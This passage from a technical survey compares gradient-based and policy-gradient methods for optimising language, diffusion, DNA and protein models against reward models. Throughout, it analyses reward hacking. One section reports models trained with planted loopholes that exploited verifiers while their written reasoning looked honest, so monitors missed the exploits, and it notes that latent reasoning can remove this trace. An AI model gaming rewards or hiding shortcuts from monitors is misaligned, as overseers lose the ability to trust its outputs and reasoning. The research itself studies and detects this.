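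The argument works when one token has nearly all the probability, but entropy is also low when two tokens are tied. For Dream, log K is about 11, and a tie between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The hard token's weight is then about 0.06, so the reward model's input is very close to the midpoint between the two tokens. If the two tokens in the example above belonged to such a vocabulary, a policy at p = 0.531 would still score about 2.0, whichever token it drew. The hard token gets more than half the weight only when the entropy exceeds that of a uniform choice among about 245 tokens.

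A different weight wouldn't fix the example either, because with this reward the average gradient is 6.8 − 12.8p for every value of w. Real reward models may not have such a peak between tokens, and only testing can show how much harm mixtures do in practice.

### What steering achieved

Tejaswi and colleagues steered Dream with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They generated four responses of up to 128 tokens for each prompt, using prompts from the benchmarks RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. The baseline, best-of-four, generates four responses without steering and picks the one with the highest reward. A separate 72-billion-parameter model, LMUnit, scored response quality from 1 to 5.

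The table gives the results at a sampling temperature of 0.7. "Reward" is the reward of the best of the four responses.

| Method | RewardBench 2, reward | Judge | JudgeBench, reward | Judge | RM-Bench, reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four, no steering | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Plain mixtures | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
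| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

EntRGi has the highest judge score on all three benchmarks, but it leads plain mixtures by only 0.01 to 0.03, with standard errors of about the same size. Plain mixtures match or beat APS throughout. Evidently this reward model handles unfamiliar inputs better than the two-token example suggests, at least when each denoising step includes only a few gradient updates.

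The gain over no steering is also small, about 0.06 on the judge's scale when averaged over the benchmarks. The gap is larger at a temperature of 0.1, where EntRGi averages 4.07 and unsteered best-of-four sampling averages 3.81, because the four unsteered responses have nearly equal rewards and picking the best one achieves little. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lifts the unsteered average to 4.03.

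Steering also takes extra time. In a speed test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with three gradient updates per step ran at about half the speed of best-of-four, so a fairer baseline would pick the best of roughly eight responses. With one update per step, the speeds were about equal. EntRGi then had a higher average reward, but its best response scored higher than the baseline's with one reward model and lower with another.

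A further difficulty is that many reward models use a different vocabulary from the language model they score. About half the tokens of LLaDA, another masked diffusion model, are missing from the vocabularies of the reward models that Tejaswi and colleagues used with it. They gave each missing token an embedding of zeros, so no gradient reaches it. The zeros also shrink the mixture toward zero, which probably takes it even further from real embeddings. EntRGi still got the highest reward for its best response in all six comparisons that used LLaDA, but those results don't include scores from an independent judge.

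They varied the number of gradient updates per step from one to five to look for over-optimization. The detailed results show only a slight drop in the judge's score after four updates, although they conclude that it collapses. Between four and five updates, the score fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on RM-Bench, depending on the reward model, and hardly changed or rose slightly on RewardBench 2. The experiments score only the finished text, so they can't show whether the relaxed previews received higher rewards than the sampled tokens. Comparing the two scores would test directly for the problem in the two-token example.

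### Training on steered responses

Tejaswi and colleagues also used steering to train the model, a method they call Reward Guided Reinforcement Learning (RGRL). The model writes four responses to each prompt under EntRGi's steering, and supervised training then makes those responses more probable. The reward's gradient therefore influences which examples the model learns from, but it never passes into the parameters.

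They compared RGRL with diffu-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to masked diffusion models. On prompts from real chatbot conversations, RGRL's average reward with Dream was up to 0.90 higher than diffu-GRPO's after the same number of training steps. They describe this as a 70% improvement, but percentages mean little for a reward scale without a natural zero. With LLaDA, the gain was at most 0.52.

These results are hard to interpret. The metric is the average reward of the responses generated during training, which for RGRL are apparently the steered ones, so part of its lead may come from the steering rather than from what the model learned. The same reward model both steered and scored the responses, and the comparison included no outside judge. Measured by running time, RGRL improved faster than diffu-GRPO in only one of four settings.

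### Backpropagating a reward into DNA and protein models

DRAKES, an earlier method from October 2024, does train a masked diffusion model's parameters with the reward's gradient. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) used it to design DNA and protein sequences, which have much smaller vocabularies than text (four letters for DNA and twenty for proteins).

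DRAKES replaces every draw with a Gumbel-softmax mixture and feeds it into the next step, so gradients can pass through the sampling process. At the last step, it uses the straight-through estimator to give the reward model a discrete sequence. This improved the results, which Wang and colleagues attribute to discrete sequences being closer to the reward model's training data.

To limit evaluator exploitation, they subtract a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. With an ideally flexible model, the best solution is to generate each sequence with a probability proportional to

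exp(reward / α) × (probability under the pretrained model)

where α is the strength of the penalty. Raising a sequence's reward by α makes it about 2.7 times as likely, while a sequence that the pretrained model considers nearly impossible stays rare unless its reward is very high.

For the DNA task, Wang and colleagues tried to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, for one human cell line. They trained one reward model to optimize the sequences and another, on different chromosomes, to evaluate them. They also used an independent classifier to predict whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as an active enhancer should be, and compared the frequencies of three-letter pieces with those in the most active natural sequences.

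| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible (%) | Match with natural enhancers | Log-likelihood under the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.17 | 1.5 | −0.06 | −261 |
| Pretrained model with gradient steering | 3.30 | 0.0 | −0.07 | −266 |
| Pretrained model, keeping promising partial sequences | 4.15 | 39.9 | 0.84 | −259 |
| DRAKES without the penalty | 6.44 | 82.5 | 0.31 | −281 |
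| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5 | 0.89 | −264 |

Without the penalty, the predicted activity was highest, but the sequences did worse on every other measure. The gap of 17 in log-likelihood means a typical sequence was roughly 24 million times less probable under the pretrained model. The evaluation model didn't detect the problem, even though its training data came from different chromosomes. Wang and colleagues explain that many regions are similar across chromosomes, so the two reward models probably made similar mistakes.

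Gradient steering failed more completely. It raised predicted activity to 3.30 but produced no accessible sequences. It uses the reward's slope at the current sequence to estimate the effect of changing a letter, the same kind of extrapolation that the straight-through estimator makes. Keeping the most promising partial sequences did much better, and it requires only the reward's value.

The protein results show over-optimization even more clearly. The model had to design stable sequences that fold into a given shape. Without the penalty, the evaluation model predicted that 100% of the designs were stable, but a structure-prediction network predicted that only 34.1% folded into the required shape. The overall success rate was therefore 34.1%, no better than the 34.4% before training. With the penalty, 86.4% were predicted to be stable, 91.8% had the right shape and 78.6% met both criteria.

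The evaluation model scored finished sequences made of ordinary letters and still rated the bad proteins as stable, so points between tokens can't be the whole explanation here. Evidently, a reward gradient can find real sequences that an evaluator misjudges even when the output is discrete. The experiment includes no policy-gradient training with the same reward, so it doesn't show that a pathwise gradient exploits the evaluator more than a score-function method would.

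As with DRaFT, backpropagating through fewer steps raised the score faster. Predicted activity reached 6.17 with 25 of the 128 steps, 5.61 with 50 and 4.61 with 75. But the match with natural enhancers was only 0.57 with 25 steps, compared with 0.89 with 50, so the higher-scoring sequences were again less natural. Both measures were worse with 75 steps than with 50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimizing through a long chain.

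### Why policy gradients remain the usual choice

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boulle, 2025) introduces SEPO (Score Entropy Policy Optimization), which trains discrete diffusion models on non-differentiable rewards without a relaxation. These models can estimate the ratio between the probabilities of two sequences that differ by one token, and SEPO expresses the policy gradient in terms of these ratios. As in PPO and GRPO, only the reward's value is needed, so it could come from a verifier or a physical simulation. The reward model never receives a mixture of tokens, which rules out the failure in the two-token example. A model trained with SEPO can still exploit an evaluator that overrates real sequences, so training would need a penalty or some other safeguard against that.

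Most reward training for masked language models takes this approach, partly because the common tasks are math and programming problems, which usually come with a verifier that has no useful derivative. Even with a neural reward model, a pathwise method needs the reward model's vocabulary to be compatible with the language model's. Backpropagating through many steps of a network with billions of parameters also takes a lot of compute. EntRGi avoids this by changing only the logits, and RGRL avoids it by training on finished responses.

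A policy gradient also requires approximation. The probability of each draw is known, but a masked model can reach the same response by filling in its tokens in many different orders. This makes the probability of the whole response hard to compute, so methods such as diffu-GRPO estimate it. A pathwise gradient is still less necessary for masked models than for CALM, which provides no probability for its output vectors.

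## Optimizing latent states against a reward at inference

A reward can also improve an answer without changing the model's parameters. EntRGi does this by adjusting a masked model's logits during generation. For each problem, LatentSeek and GradCuit adjust some of an ordinary language model's hidden vectors over several attempts to raise a score, then discard those vectors once they have an answer. Both compute gradients with respect to continuous vectors without differentiating the reward.

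### How LatentSeek changes its vectors

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, optimize the last hidden vector at each position, which the output layer turns into token probabilities. LatentSeek works as follows:

1. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought and an answer. LatentSeek keeps the vectors behind the first part of this text, such as the first 20%.
2. The same model reads the text and grades it from −1 (wrong) to 0 (right).
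3. If the grade is too low, LatentSeek adds the following to each vector z_t, where x_t is the token at that position, R is the grade and η is the step size:

η · R · ∂log π(x_t | z_t)/∂z_t

4. It decodes the changed vectors into tokens, and the model continues from there to a new answer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to about ten times.

This is REINFORCE applied to vectors instead of parameters. A pathwise update would need ∂R/∂z_t, which isn't available because the model grades decoded text.

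The grade is never positive, so every update makes the current tokens less likely. Suppose the chosen token at some position has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4. With a grade of −1, the update lowers the chosen token's logit by 0.4 times the step size and raises the other's by the same amount. The update would be the same if the chosen token were correct and the mistake were elsewhere. LatentSeek also picks the most probable token instead of sampling one, so the update isn't an unbiased score-function gradient.

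Each vector responds only to the probability of its own token, not to its neighbours. This probably explains why the optimized text often begins with fragments such as "thecy", even when the final answer is right.

### Most of the benefit comes from knowing when to stop

Averaged over five models, LatentSeek raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.4% to 83.3% with one answer format and from 61.6% to 77.2% with another. It gained four to five points on MATH-500. Two experiments suggest that the grade helps mainly by ending the search at the right moment.

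In one of them, Li and colleagues replaced the model's grade with a perfect verifier, which returns 0 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. Averaged over both formats, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Because the verifier has to know the correct answer already, these figures measure how often the search finds that answer, not the accuracy a user could achieve.

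In the other, they used a reward of −1 at every step. The updates have the same form as those under the perfect verifier, but the search never stops early. Accuracy on GSM8K with the second format was 63.0%, barely above the 61.6% of ordinary chain of thought. Evidently, the updates generate new attempts, and the reward mainly serves to select which one to keep. Li and colleagues describe the search with the perfect verifier as close to blind exploration.

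The model's own grades were right about 83% of the time on GSM8K. With these grades, accuracy rose quickly over the first iterations, levelled off, and later rose again. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the grades. They also warn that changing too many vectors can make the grades unreliable, particularly when the decoded text stops making sense.

### GradCuit connects the vectors to every later token

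*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) changes vectors in the middle of the network. It adds a fixed phrase after the prompt asking the model to solve the problem step by step, runs this phrase through the first half of the layers, and optimizes the resulting vectors. Every response token can attend to these vectors through the remaining layers, so each token's probability has a derivative with respect to all of them.

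The model again checks its own work, but it sees only the question and the final answer. It returns 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. For the inserted vectors z, the gradient is

R · Σ ∂log π(x_t | earlier tokens, z)/∂z

where the sum runs over all tokens of the response. The code treats the reward and the tokens as constants, so this too has the form of a score-function gradient. The search ends as soon as the model accepts an answer, which means that R is −1 in every update that takes place. Each update therefore makes the whole rejected response less likely, including any correct steps in it. The model then writes a new response, and after ten updates GradCuit returns the latest one even if the model has rejected it.

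The experiments cover Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Qwen3 4B. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each cell gives two accuracies averaged over the five models, the first for answers in a box and the second for answers in JSON, a structured data format.

| Method | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
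| Chain of thought | 30.2 / 31.1 | 85.4 / 80.3 | 66.1 / 54.0 | 57.9 |
| Most common of five answers | 35.2 / 36.8 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.9 / 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Best of five by the model's own check | 31.0 / 36.6 | 86.6 / 78.9 | 67.4 / 60.3 | 60.1 |
| LatentSeek | 36.8 / 35.2 | 86.3 / 81.0 | 69.2 / 56.1 | 60.8 |
| GradCuit | 39.0 / 37.2 | 88.8 / 84.8 | 72.0 / 65.0 | 64.5 |

GradCuit has the highest average in every column but isn't best for every model. On GPQA-Diamond with boxed answers, Qwen3 4B scored 52.5% with GradCuit and 58.6% when it reconsidered each rejected answer once.

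LatentSeek gained much less in Yu and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Li and colleagues measured 50.2% with an ordinary chain of thought and a boxed answer, and 78.5% with LatentSeek. Yu and colleagues measured 81.7% without LatentSeek and 82.6% with it. Much of the original gain on this model probably came from making up for a weak baseline.

The best-of-five row is the nearest thing to a comparison between gradient updates and sampling, because both methods use the same check. GradCuit leads by more than four points, but the two differ in several other ways:

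- GradCuit starts from the model's most probable response, while best-of-five draws all its responses at random.
- Only GradCuit adds the step-by-step phrase to the prompt.
- GradCuit can write up to eleven responses to a hard problem, although it averages only 2.4.

A fairer baseline would start from the same first response, use the same phrase and keep sampling until the model accepts an answer.

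Yu and colleagues' ablation separates some of these effects. With boxed answers, accuracy averaged 60.5% for an ordinary chain of thought, 62.0% with the phrase alone, 64.2% when the vectors moved in random directions until the model accepted an answer, and 66.6% when they followed the gradient. The gradient thus accounts for at most 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained. That figure is uncertain because the random steps were much shorter than the gradient steps. A random step's total length equals the learning rate, whereas the first step of the Adam optimizer moves nearly every coordinate by about that amount. The phrase has roughly 40,000 coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B, which would make the gradient step about 200 times longer.

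Repeated attempts can exploit the evaluator's mistakes even though neither method gives the optimizer a derivative of the evaluator. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and accepts 10% of its own wrong answers. If these errors were independent, it would accept at least one of eleven wrong answers 69% of the time. The average reward would rise with the number of attempts even though the model never solved the problem.

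### A reward model for Huginn's latent thoughts

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained an evaluator that works directly on latent thoughts, as CoRe's reward model does for video. They worked mainly with Huginn-3.5B, a looped model from Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025). Huginn starts from random noise, runs the same block of layers 32 times, and decodes the last state into text. Together, the states after each loop form one latent thought. Different starting noise can lead to different thoughts and a different answer.

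The reward model is a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct. It averages each latent thought over the token positions and processes the sequence of 32 averages with a two-layer transformer. Du and colleagues trained it on several attempts at each training problem, labelled right or wrong. On new problems, it scored a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 99% of the time on SVAMP (simple word problems), 88% on GSM8K, 81% on MBPP (short Python programs) and 67% on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

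At inference, Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) uses this classifier to choose among finished attempts:

1. Huginn makes 20 attempts from different starting noise, and the classifier gives each a score r.
2. LTO picks one attempt at random and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest of the 20 scores.
3. If it rejects the attempt, it picks again, until it accepts one.

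For example, suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and β is 0.1. Their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.007, so LTO selects the first attempt 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third less than 1%. When β is very small, LTO almost always selects the highest-scoring attempt, as in best-of-N sampling. A larger β favours high scores less strongly. The 20 attempts therefore get the same kind of exponential weighting as in DRAKES.

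LTO computes no gradient of any kind, and every thought it can choose is one that Huginn produced on its own.

| Huginn-3.5B | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Symbolic (%) | SVAMP (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Highest confidence | 34.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 28.8 |
| LTO | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

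The gains are modest partly because Huginn's attempts at a problem are usually all right or all wrong. Of the 1,000 SVAMP problems, it got all 20 attempts wrong on 454 and all 20 right on 486, which leaves only 60 where the choice of attempt matters. Picking at random would solve about 31 of these, and LTO solved about 52. The classifier can therefore tell good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, and doesn't just recognize easy problems. With 16 loops instead of 32, the attempts varied more, and LTO raised GSM8K accuracy from 33.3% to 43.4%.

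Du and colleagues also applied LTO to ordinary language models by treating each layer's output as a step of latent thought. On GSM8K, LTO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for majority voting. However, the classifier was trained on labelled attempts, while majority voting uses no labels. Comparing LTO with a reward model trained on the text of the same attempts would show how much of the benefit comes from using latent thoughts rather than text.

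### What following the classifier's gradient could change

The classifier is differentiable, so one could move a latent thought toward a higher score. Du and colleagues didn't try this, so its effect can only be inferred. They warn that even selection, if unconstrained, could exploit the classifier's errors. In their tests, however, accuracy kept improving up to 20 attempts, and every β from 0.001 to 0.1 beat the base model.

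Sampling offers some protection because it rarely produces unusual states. Suppose that moving in one direction in latent space raises the score without affecting the answer, and that Huginn's sampled thoughts vary along it with a standard deviation of 1. The furthest of 20 samples in that direction would be about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean on average, and finding one beyond 6 would take about a billion samples. Gradient ascent with steps of 0.5 would reach 6 in 12 updates, where the classifier had no training examples.

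Huginn's design would make this problem worse if someone edited the stored vectors directly, because the classifier reads all 32 latent thoughts but the answer depends only on the last. An optimizer could therefore raise the score by changing the first 31 without changing the answer. Optimizing the starting noise and rerunning the loops would be safer, because Huginn would still compute every later thought itself. That requires backpropagating through 32 loops, and the optimizer could still find unusual noise that leads to thoughts the classifier overrates.

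CFRL's frozen critic shows how badly a latent evaluator can fail when a model is trained on its gradient. At inference, each problem starts afresh, so errors don't accumulate in the parameters, and a limit of a few steps might prevent most of the damage. But there is usually no verifier to keep correcting the evaluator, whereas CFRL had one for its unfrozen critic.

Some methods already optimize latent vectors against a reward computed from the model's internal predictions. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) rewards an image-and-text model when its token predictions become more concentrated from one latent thought to the next. The method adds Gaussian noise to the thoughts and moves them along that noise in proportion to the reward, which is a score-function update. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2026) also optimizes latent thoughts for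 each problem, using a confidence reward and random perturbations. A model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so such rewards can be exploited even without a pathwise gradient.

In *∇-Reasoner*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do follow a reward model's gradient at inference, but they adjust token logits instead of latent thoughts. After the model writes a full response, they use the straight-through estimator to adjust the logits at every position. They expect that maximizing the reward alone would risk reward hacking, so the objective also includes the text's likelihood under the language model. The method then draws only the next token from the adjusted logits. If this token differs from the original, the model writes a new continuation, and the method keeps the new token only if the new text earns a higher reward.

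This last check uses real text, so it rejects changes that raise the score only for continuous states between tokens. It can't reject text that the reward model scores too highly, because it relies on the same model. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy gain of over 20% on a difficult mathematics benchmark, with 10% to 40% fewer model calls than strong baselines. Some of that gain may come from the check, which picks between two sampled continuations, as best-of-N does.

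One could test the risk directly in latent space using only Du and colleagues' classifier and Huginn. This would involve optimizing the starting noise for a growing number of steps, recording the classifier's score and the true accuracy at each step count, and comparing them with the best of a set of random attempts that used the same total compute.

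## What discrete tokens protect, compared across the cases

Three obstacles can keep a reward's derivative from reaching a language model's parameters: sampled reasoning tokens, the decoding of the answer, and an evaluator that is a program or a person. The table shows which obstacles remain in each case, what the researchers differentiated, and what exploitation they saw.

| Case | Obstacles that remain | Differentiated | Exploitation observed |
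|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model with GRPO and a verifier | All three | Neither evaluator nor critic | Yes, with a badly designed reward |
| Image and video generators | None | Evaluator | Near-identical images, collapsed videos |
| Coconut or sampled continuous thoughts with a verifier | Decoding and program, plus any reasoning still in text | Neither | Hardly measured |
| Latent thoughts with a linear critic | Decoding and program | Critic | Predicted reward rose, accuracy did not |
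| CALM | Tokens between chunks, decoding | No reward training yet | Not tested |
| FLM steered by a classifier | None, since near one-hot outputs replace decoding | Evaluator | Unclear |
| ELF with CFRL | Decoding and program | Critic | Collapse when the critic was frozen |
| Masked diffusion with EntRGi | Sampled tokens and decoding, both relaxed | Evaluator | Little sign after a few updates |
| DNA and protein models with DRAKES | Sampled tokens and decoding, both relaxed | Evaluator | Unnatural sequences without a penalty |
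| LatentSeek and GradCuit | Sampled tokens and decoding | Neither | Not measured separately |

Han and colleagues describe decoding as ELF's only obstacle, but the verifier is another, and their critic gets around both.

Models exploited a frozen scorer in every case where researchers trained them on its gradient without some further restraint. That doesn't show that the gradient was the cause, because those cases also used a learned scorer, while most of the others used a program that checks answers exactly and leaves little to exploit. Only the comparison of PPO with backpropagation in image generators changes the estimator while keeping the reward fixed, and it has other confounds. This section therefore examines separately five ways in which discrete tokens might have protected evaluators.

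### Keeping the evaluator's gradient out of reach

GRPO can reinforce an evaluator's mistake only after the model has sampled an output that triggers it, whereas a derivative gives the slope of the score along every coordinate of the output at once. Image generators, EntRGi, DRAKES and the steered version of FLM use this slope, and CFRL uses a critic's slope. Coconut, LEPO and LatentSeek also backpropagate into continuous vectors, but they use neither slope.

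The best evidence that the reward's gradient matters is still the image generator that learned to give mice cat-like textures. It is less clear how much a score-function method would have exploited the same reward. Tighkhorshid and colleagues give another reason to expect less exploitation, which is that PPO clips each update, but they also point out that clipping doesn't limit how far many updates together can move the model. Hiding the gradient probably makes some of the reward's mistakes harder to find, but sampling can still find many of them.

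### Giving the evaluator only real text

In ordinary training, a reward model scores only strings of tokens, the kind of input it was built for. EntRGi and steered FLM give it mixtures of tokens instead, and CFRL's critic gets noisy vectors. Coconut, LEPO, LatentSeek and GradCuit keep the protection of discrete tokens because their evaluators take decoded answers as input.

CFRL keeps the protection of discrete tokens for the verifier but not for the critic, and only the critic failed. The mixtures in EntRGi seem to have done much less harm, at least over a few gradient updates per step.

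A model can also exploit a reward model with real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens, and a reward model trains on a tiny fraction of them. The proteins that DRAKES's evaluation model misjudged, for example, were made of ordinary amino acids. Restricting the evaluator to real tokens removes its errors on inputs that lie between tokens, but not its errors on sequences of real tokens.

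### Slowing the search with noise

A noisy gradient may protect an evaluator simply because training ends before it reaches an exploit. A simplified model shows how much noise to expect. Suppose the reward rises along one direction in a space of d random numbers, and we average the score-function gradient over N responses. The cosine between this average and the true direction is then about

1/√(1 + d/N)

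With ELF's 1.8 million random numbers and 2,048 responses, this gives 0.03, which fits ELF's measured gradient, where no signal was detectable. GPT-2 makes only a few dozen random choices per response on the same task.

Noise is therefore a weak argument for discrete tokens. Discrete tokens give a score-function method fewer random choices to sort out, so moving to a continuous model slows its search. The protection that noise provides disappears only when researchers also switch to a pathwise gradient, as in CFRL and DRaFT. Noise also slows useful learning, and a longer run can offset the noise, as when PPO eventually produced artifacts in the image generators of Tighkhorshid and colleagues.

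### Measuring drift with token probabilities

Many training methods penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a token model is the average over its own responses of

Σ log( π(token) / π₀(token) )

where π₀ is the starting model. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, that token adds log 4, or about 1.39. The two networks compute these probabilities anyway, so the penalty is cheap.

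CALM can't use this formula because it has no probability for its output vectors. Coconut can use it only for the text after its latent thoughts, so the thoughts themselves can drift as long as the text stays about equally probable. Masked diffusion models have to estimate it. But a model doesn't need tokens to have a KL penalty. If a diffusion model and its starting version draw the next state from normal distributions with the same spread σ, the divergence for that step is

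‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

where μ and μ₀ are the two means. Tighkhorshid and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.02 on ImageNet-64 and left it out on COCO. Han and colleagues tried a KL penalty on ELF's score-function training and found it unnecessary.

The right penalty strength is also hard to know in advance. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, added a KL penalty to DRaFT. On one reward, a weight of 10 gave good images with Stable Diffusion XL, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours on an H100 GPU.

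The KL penalty may do little to prevent reward exploitation. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with PPO. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar kinds of exploitation at comparable rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how quickly exploitation develops. Their comparison is qualitative, but it fits a result from text models. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, found that KL divergence grew in much the same way in a model that exploited a planted loophole and in one trained without the loophole, so a large divergence is a poor indicator of exploitation.

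DRAKES seems to contradict this, since its penalty more than doubled the share of successful proteins. Both findings could be right, because the penalty's effect depends on its strength, α. Full training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/α). Suppose an exploit has an original probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. At α = 0.1, the fully trained model produces the exploit about 2% of the time. At α = 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. The penalty therefore only delays the exploit unless α is large enough to keep the exploit rare in the fully trained model. Comparing runs at equal reward also ignores the purpose of a strong penalty, which is to keep the reward from rising that far.

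### Leaving exploits in readable text

Every architecture discussed here gives its answer in tokens, so a person can read it. But latent reasoning removes some of the written account of how the model reached that answer. Coconut and CODI remove most of it, while LEPO and SWITCH keep much of their reasoning in text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior, but describes the method as promising but imperfect and warns that it may be fragile. Wang and colleagues tested the method's limits by training ordinary language models in environments with planted loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the model learned to write a normal solution and put a minus sign in front of the result.

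A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning often missed these exploits. On a model that had learned to use the disguised answers, the monitor's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1, levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The written reasoning looked like honest work even when the model had taken the answer from the prompt.

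Wang and colleagues detect such cases with TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which cuts off a model's reasoning at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. A model that uses a shortcut can often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that uses no shortcut needs most of its reasoning. TRACE scored close to 1 on the math problems and about 0.6 on the programming problems.

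TRACE also needs written reasoning. One small model stopped writing any once it had learned its loophole, so neither method worked on it. A test similar to TRACE might be possible with Coconut by forcing an answer after each latent thought. But a latent thought can hold far more information than a token, so an early answer would be weaker evidence of cheating. Readable reasoning therefore gives partial protection, which latent reasoning can remove without changing the reward's gradient.

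### The argument that the objective is to blame

Perhaps the choice of estimator matters little, because any method that maximizes a flawed reward will exploit its flaws. Jena and colleagues prove a version of this for image generators. They ask which distribution p over images x maximizes the average reward

∫ p(x) · r(x) dx

when the probabilities must add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier β brings that constraint into the objective:

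∫ p(x) · (r(x) − β) dx + β

Wherever r(x) is less than β, any probability lowers the total, so p(x) must be zero. If r(x) were greater than β anywhere, adding probability there would raise the total without limit. So β must equal the highest possible reward, and all the probability must be on images with that reward. If one image has the highest reward, the best generator produces only that image. If several tie, any mixture of them is equally good.

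The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that no penalty keeps it near its starting point, and that the reward is smooth and reaches a maximum without being flat there. It doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it applies to both DRaFT and DDPO. It also explains why randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor didn't stop DRaFT from collapsing. Averaging a reward model over random deletions gives another fixed reward function, which has its own maximum.

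But "reward hacking" in this proof means a loss of diversity. Even with a perfect reward model, a generator that always produced the single best picture would count as hacking it. The proof also doesn't apply to a typical math verifier, because every correct answer gets the same maximum score of 1. It shows only that maximizing an average reward gives no reason to keep variety, and doesn't cover evaluators' mistakes.

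Exploitation also occurs with score-function methods, which don't use the derivative of the reward, so a flawed objective is evidently enough to cause it. Liang and colleagues trained a generator with PPO on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects and relations in the prompt. The generator often drew the right objects but simplified the scene and left out the background, sometimes very early in training. Adding a human-preference reward delayed this but did not eliminate it. Training on GenEval and two other rewards together also lowered the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.976 to 0.924.

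The proof describes the optimum, but real training stops well before it. DRaFT raises its reward much faster than DDPO, so it gets much closer to collapse with the same budget. If exploitation depended only on the reward reached, stopping DRaFT earlier would remove this difference.

A difference could remain even then, because researchers often backpropagate through a noiseless sampler. Suppose the output is one number x, with a true quality of x, and the evaluator adds a small error:

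r(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(100x)

The error has a peak about every 0.063. A model with a noiseless sampler can learn to place each output on a peak and gain 0.1. If the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model can't aim that precisely, and the error averages out almost completely. Part of the protection might therefore come from sampling noise in the output, whichever estimator is used.

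In text, the argument has a larger gap, because the methods that differentiate an evaluator or critic don't maximize the original objective. A relaxed model maximizes the score of token mixtures, and CFRL maximizes the critic's prediction. Pure tokens are among the possible mixtures, so the best mixture scores at least as high as the best token. Any excess may come from a point that corresponds to no text, as in the earlier two-token example, and decoding then makes that gain worthless. The problem is still the objective then, but researchers changed the objective because they needed a derivative.

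### Blind spots and loopholes

How much a gradient helps also depends on what is wrong with the evaluator. A learned scorer has blind spots, which are inputs it scores too highly because training never corrected it on them. A program or test environment has loopholes, such as a check that accepts the wrong format or a file that contains the answers.

Backpropagation can usually compute a slope that leads toward a blind spot, but usually not one that leads toward a loophole. When a verifier accepts every negative number, it outputs 0 for the answer 48 and 1 for −48, and no derivative at 48 points toward −48. The model has to produce a negative answer by chance or work out that one would pass. The loopholes that Wang and colleagues studied were easy to find in this way. Their flawed code verifier, for example, accepted any program containing the word "else", which programs often contain anyway.

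Training can run for a long time without finding a rare loophole. If a model exploits one in an average of one response per million, there is only about a 7% chance that it will do so in 77,000 responses, roughly the number in one of CFRL's score-function runs. A critic's gradient wouldn't reliably help until the critic had learned from a few such successes.

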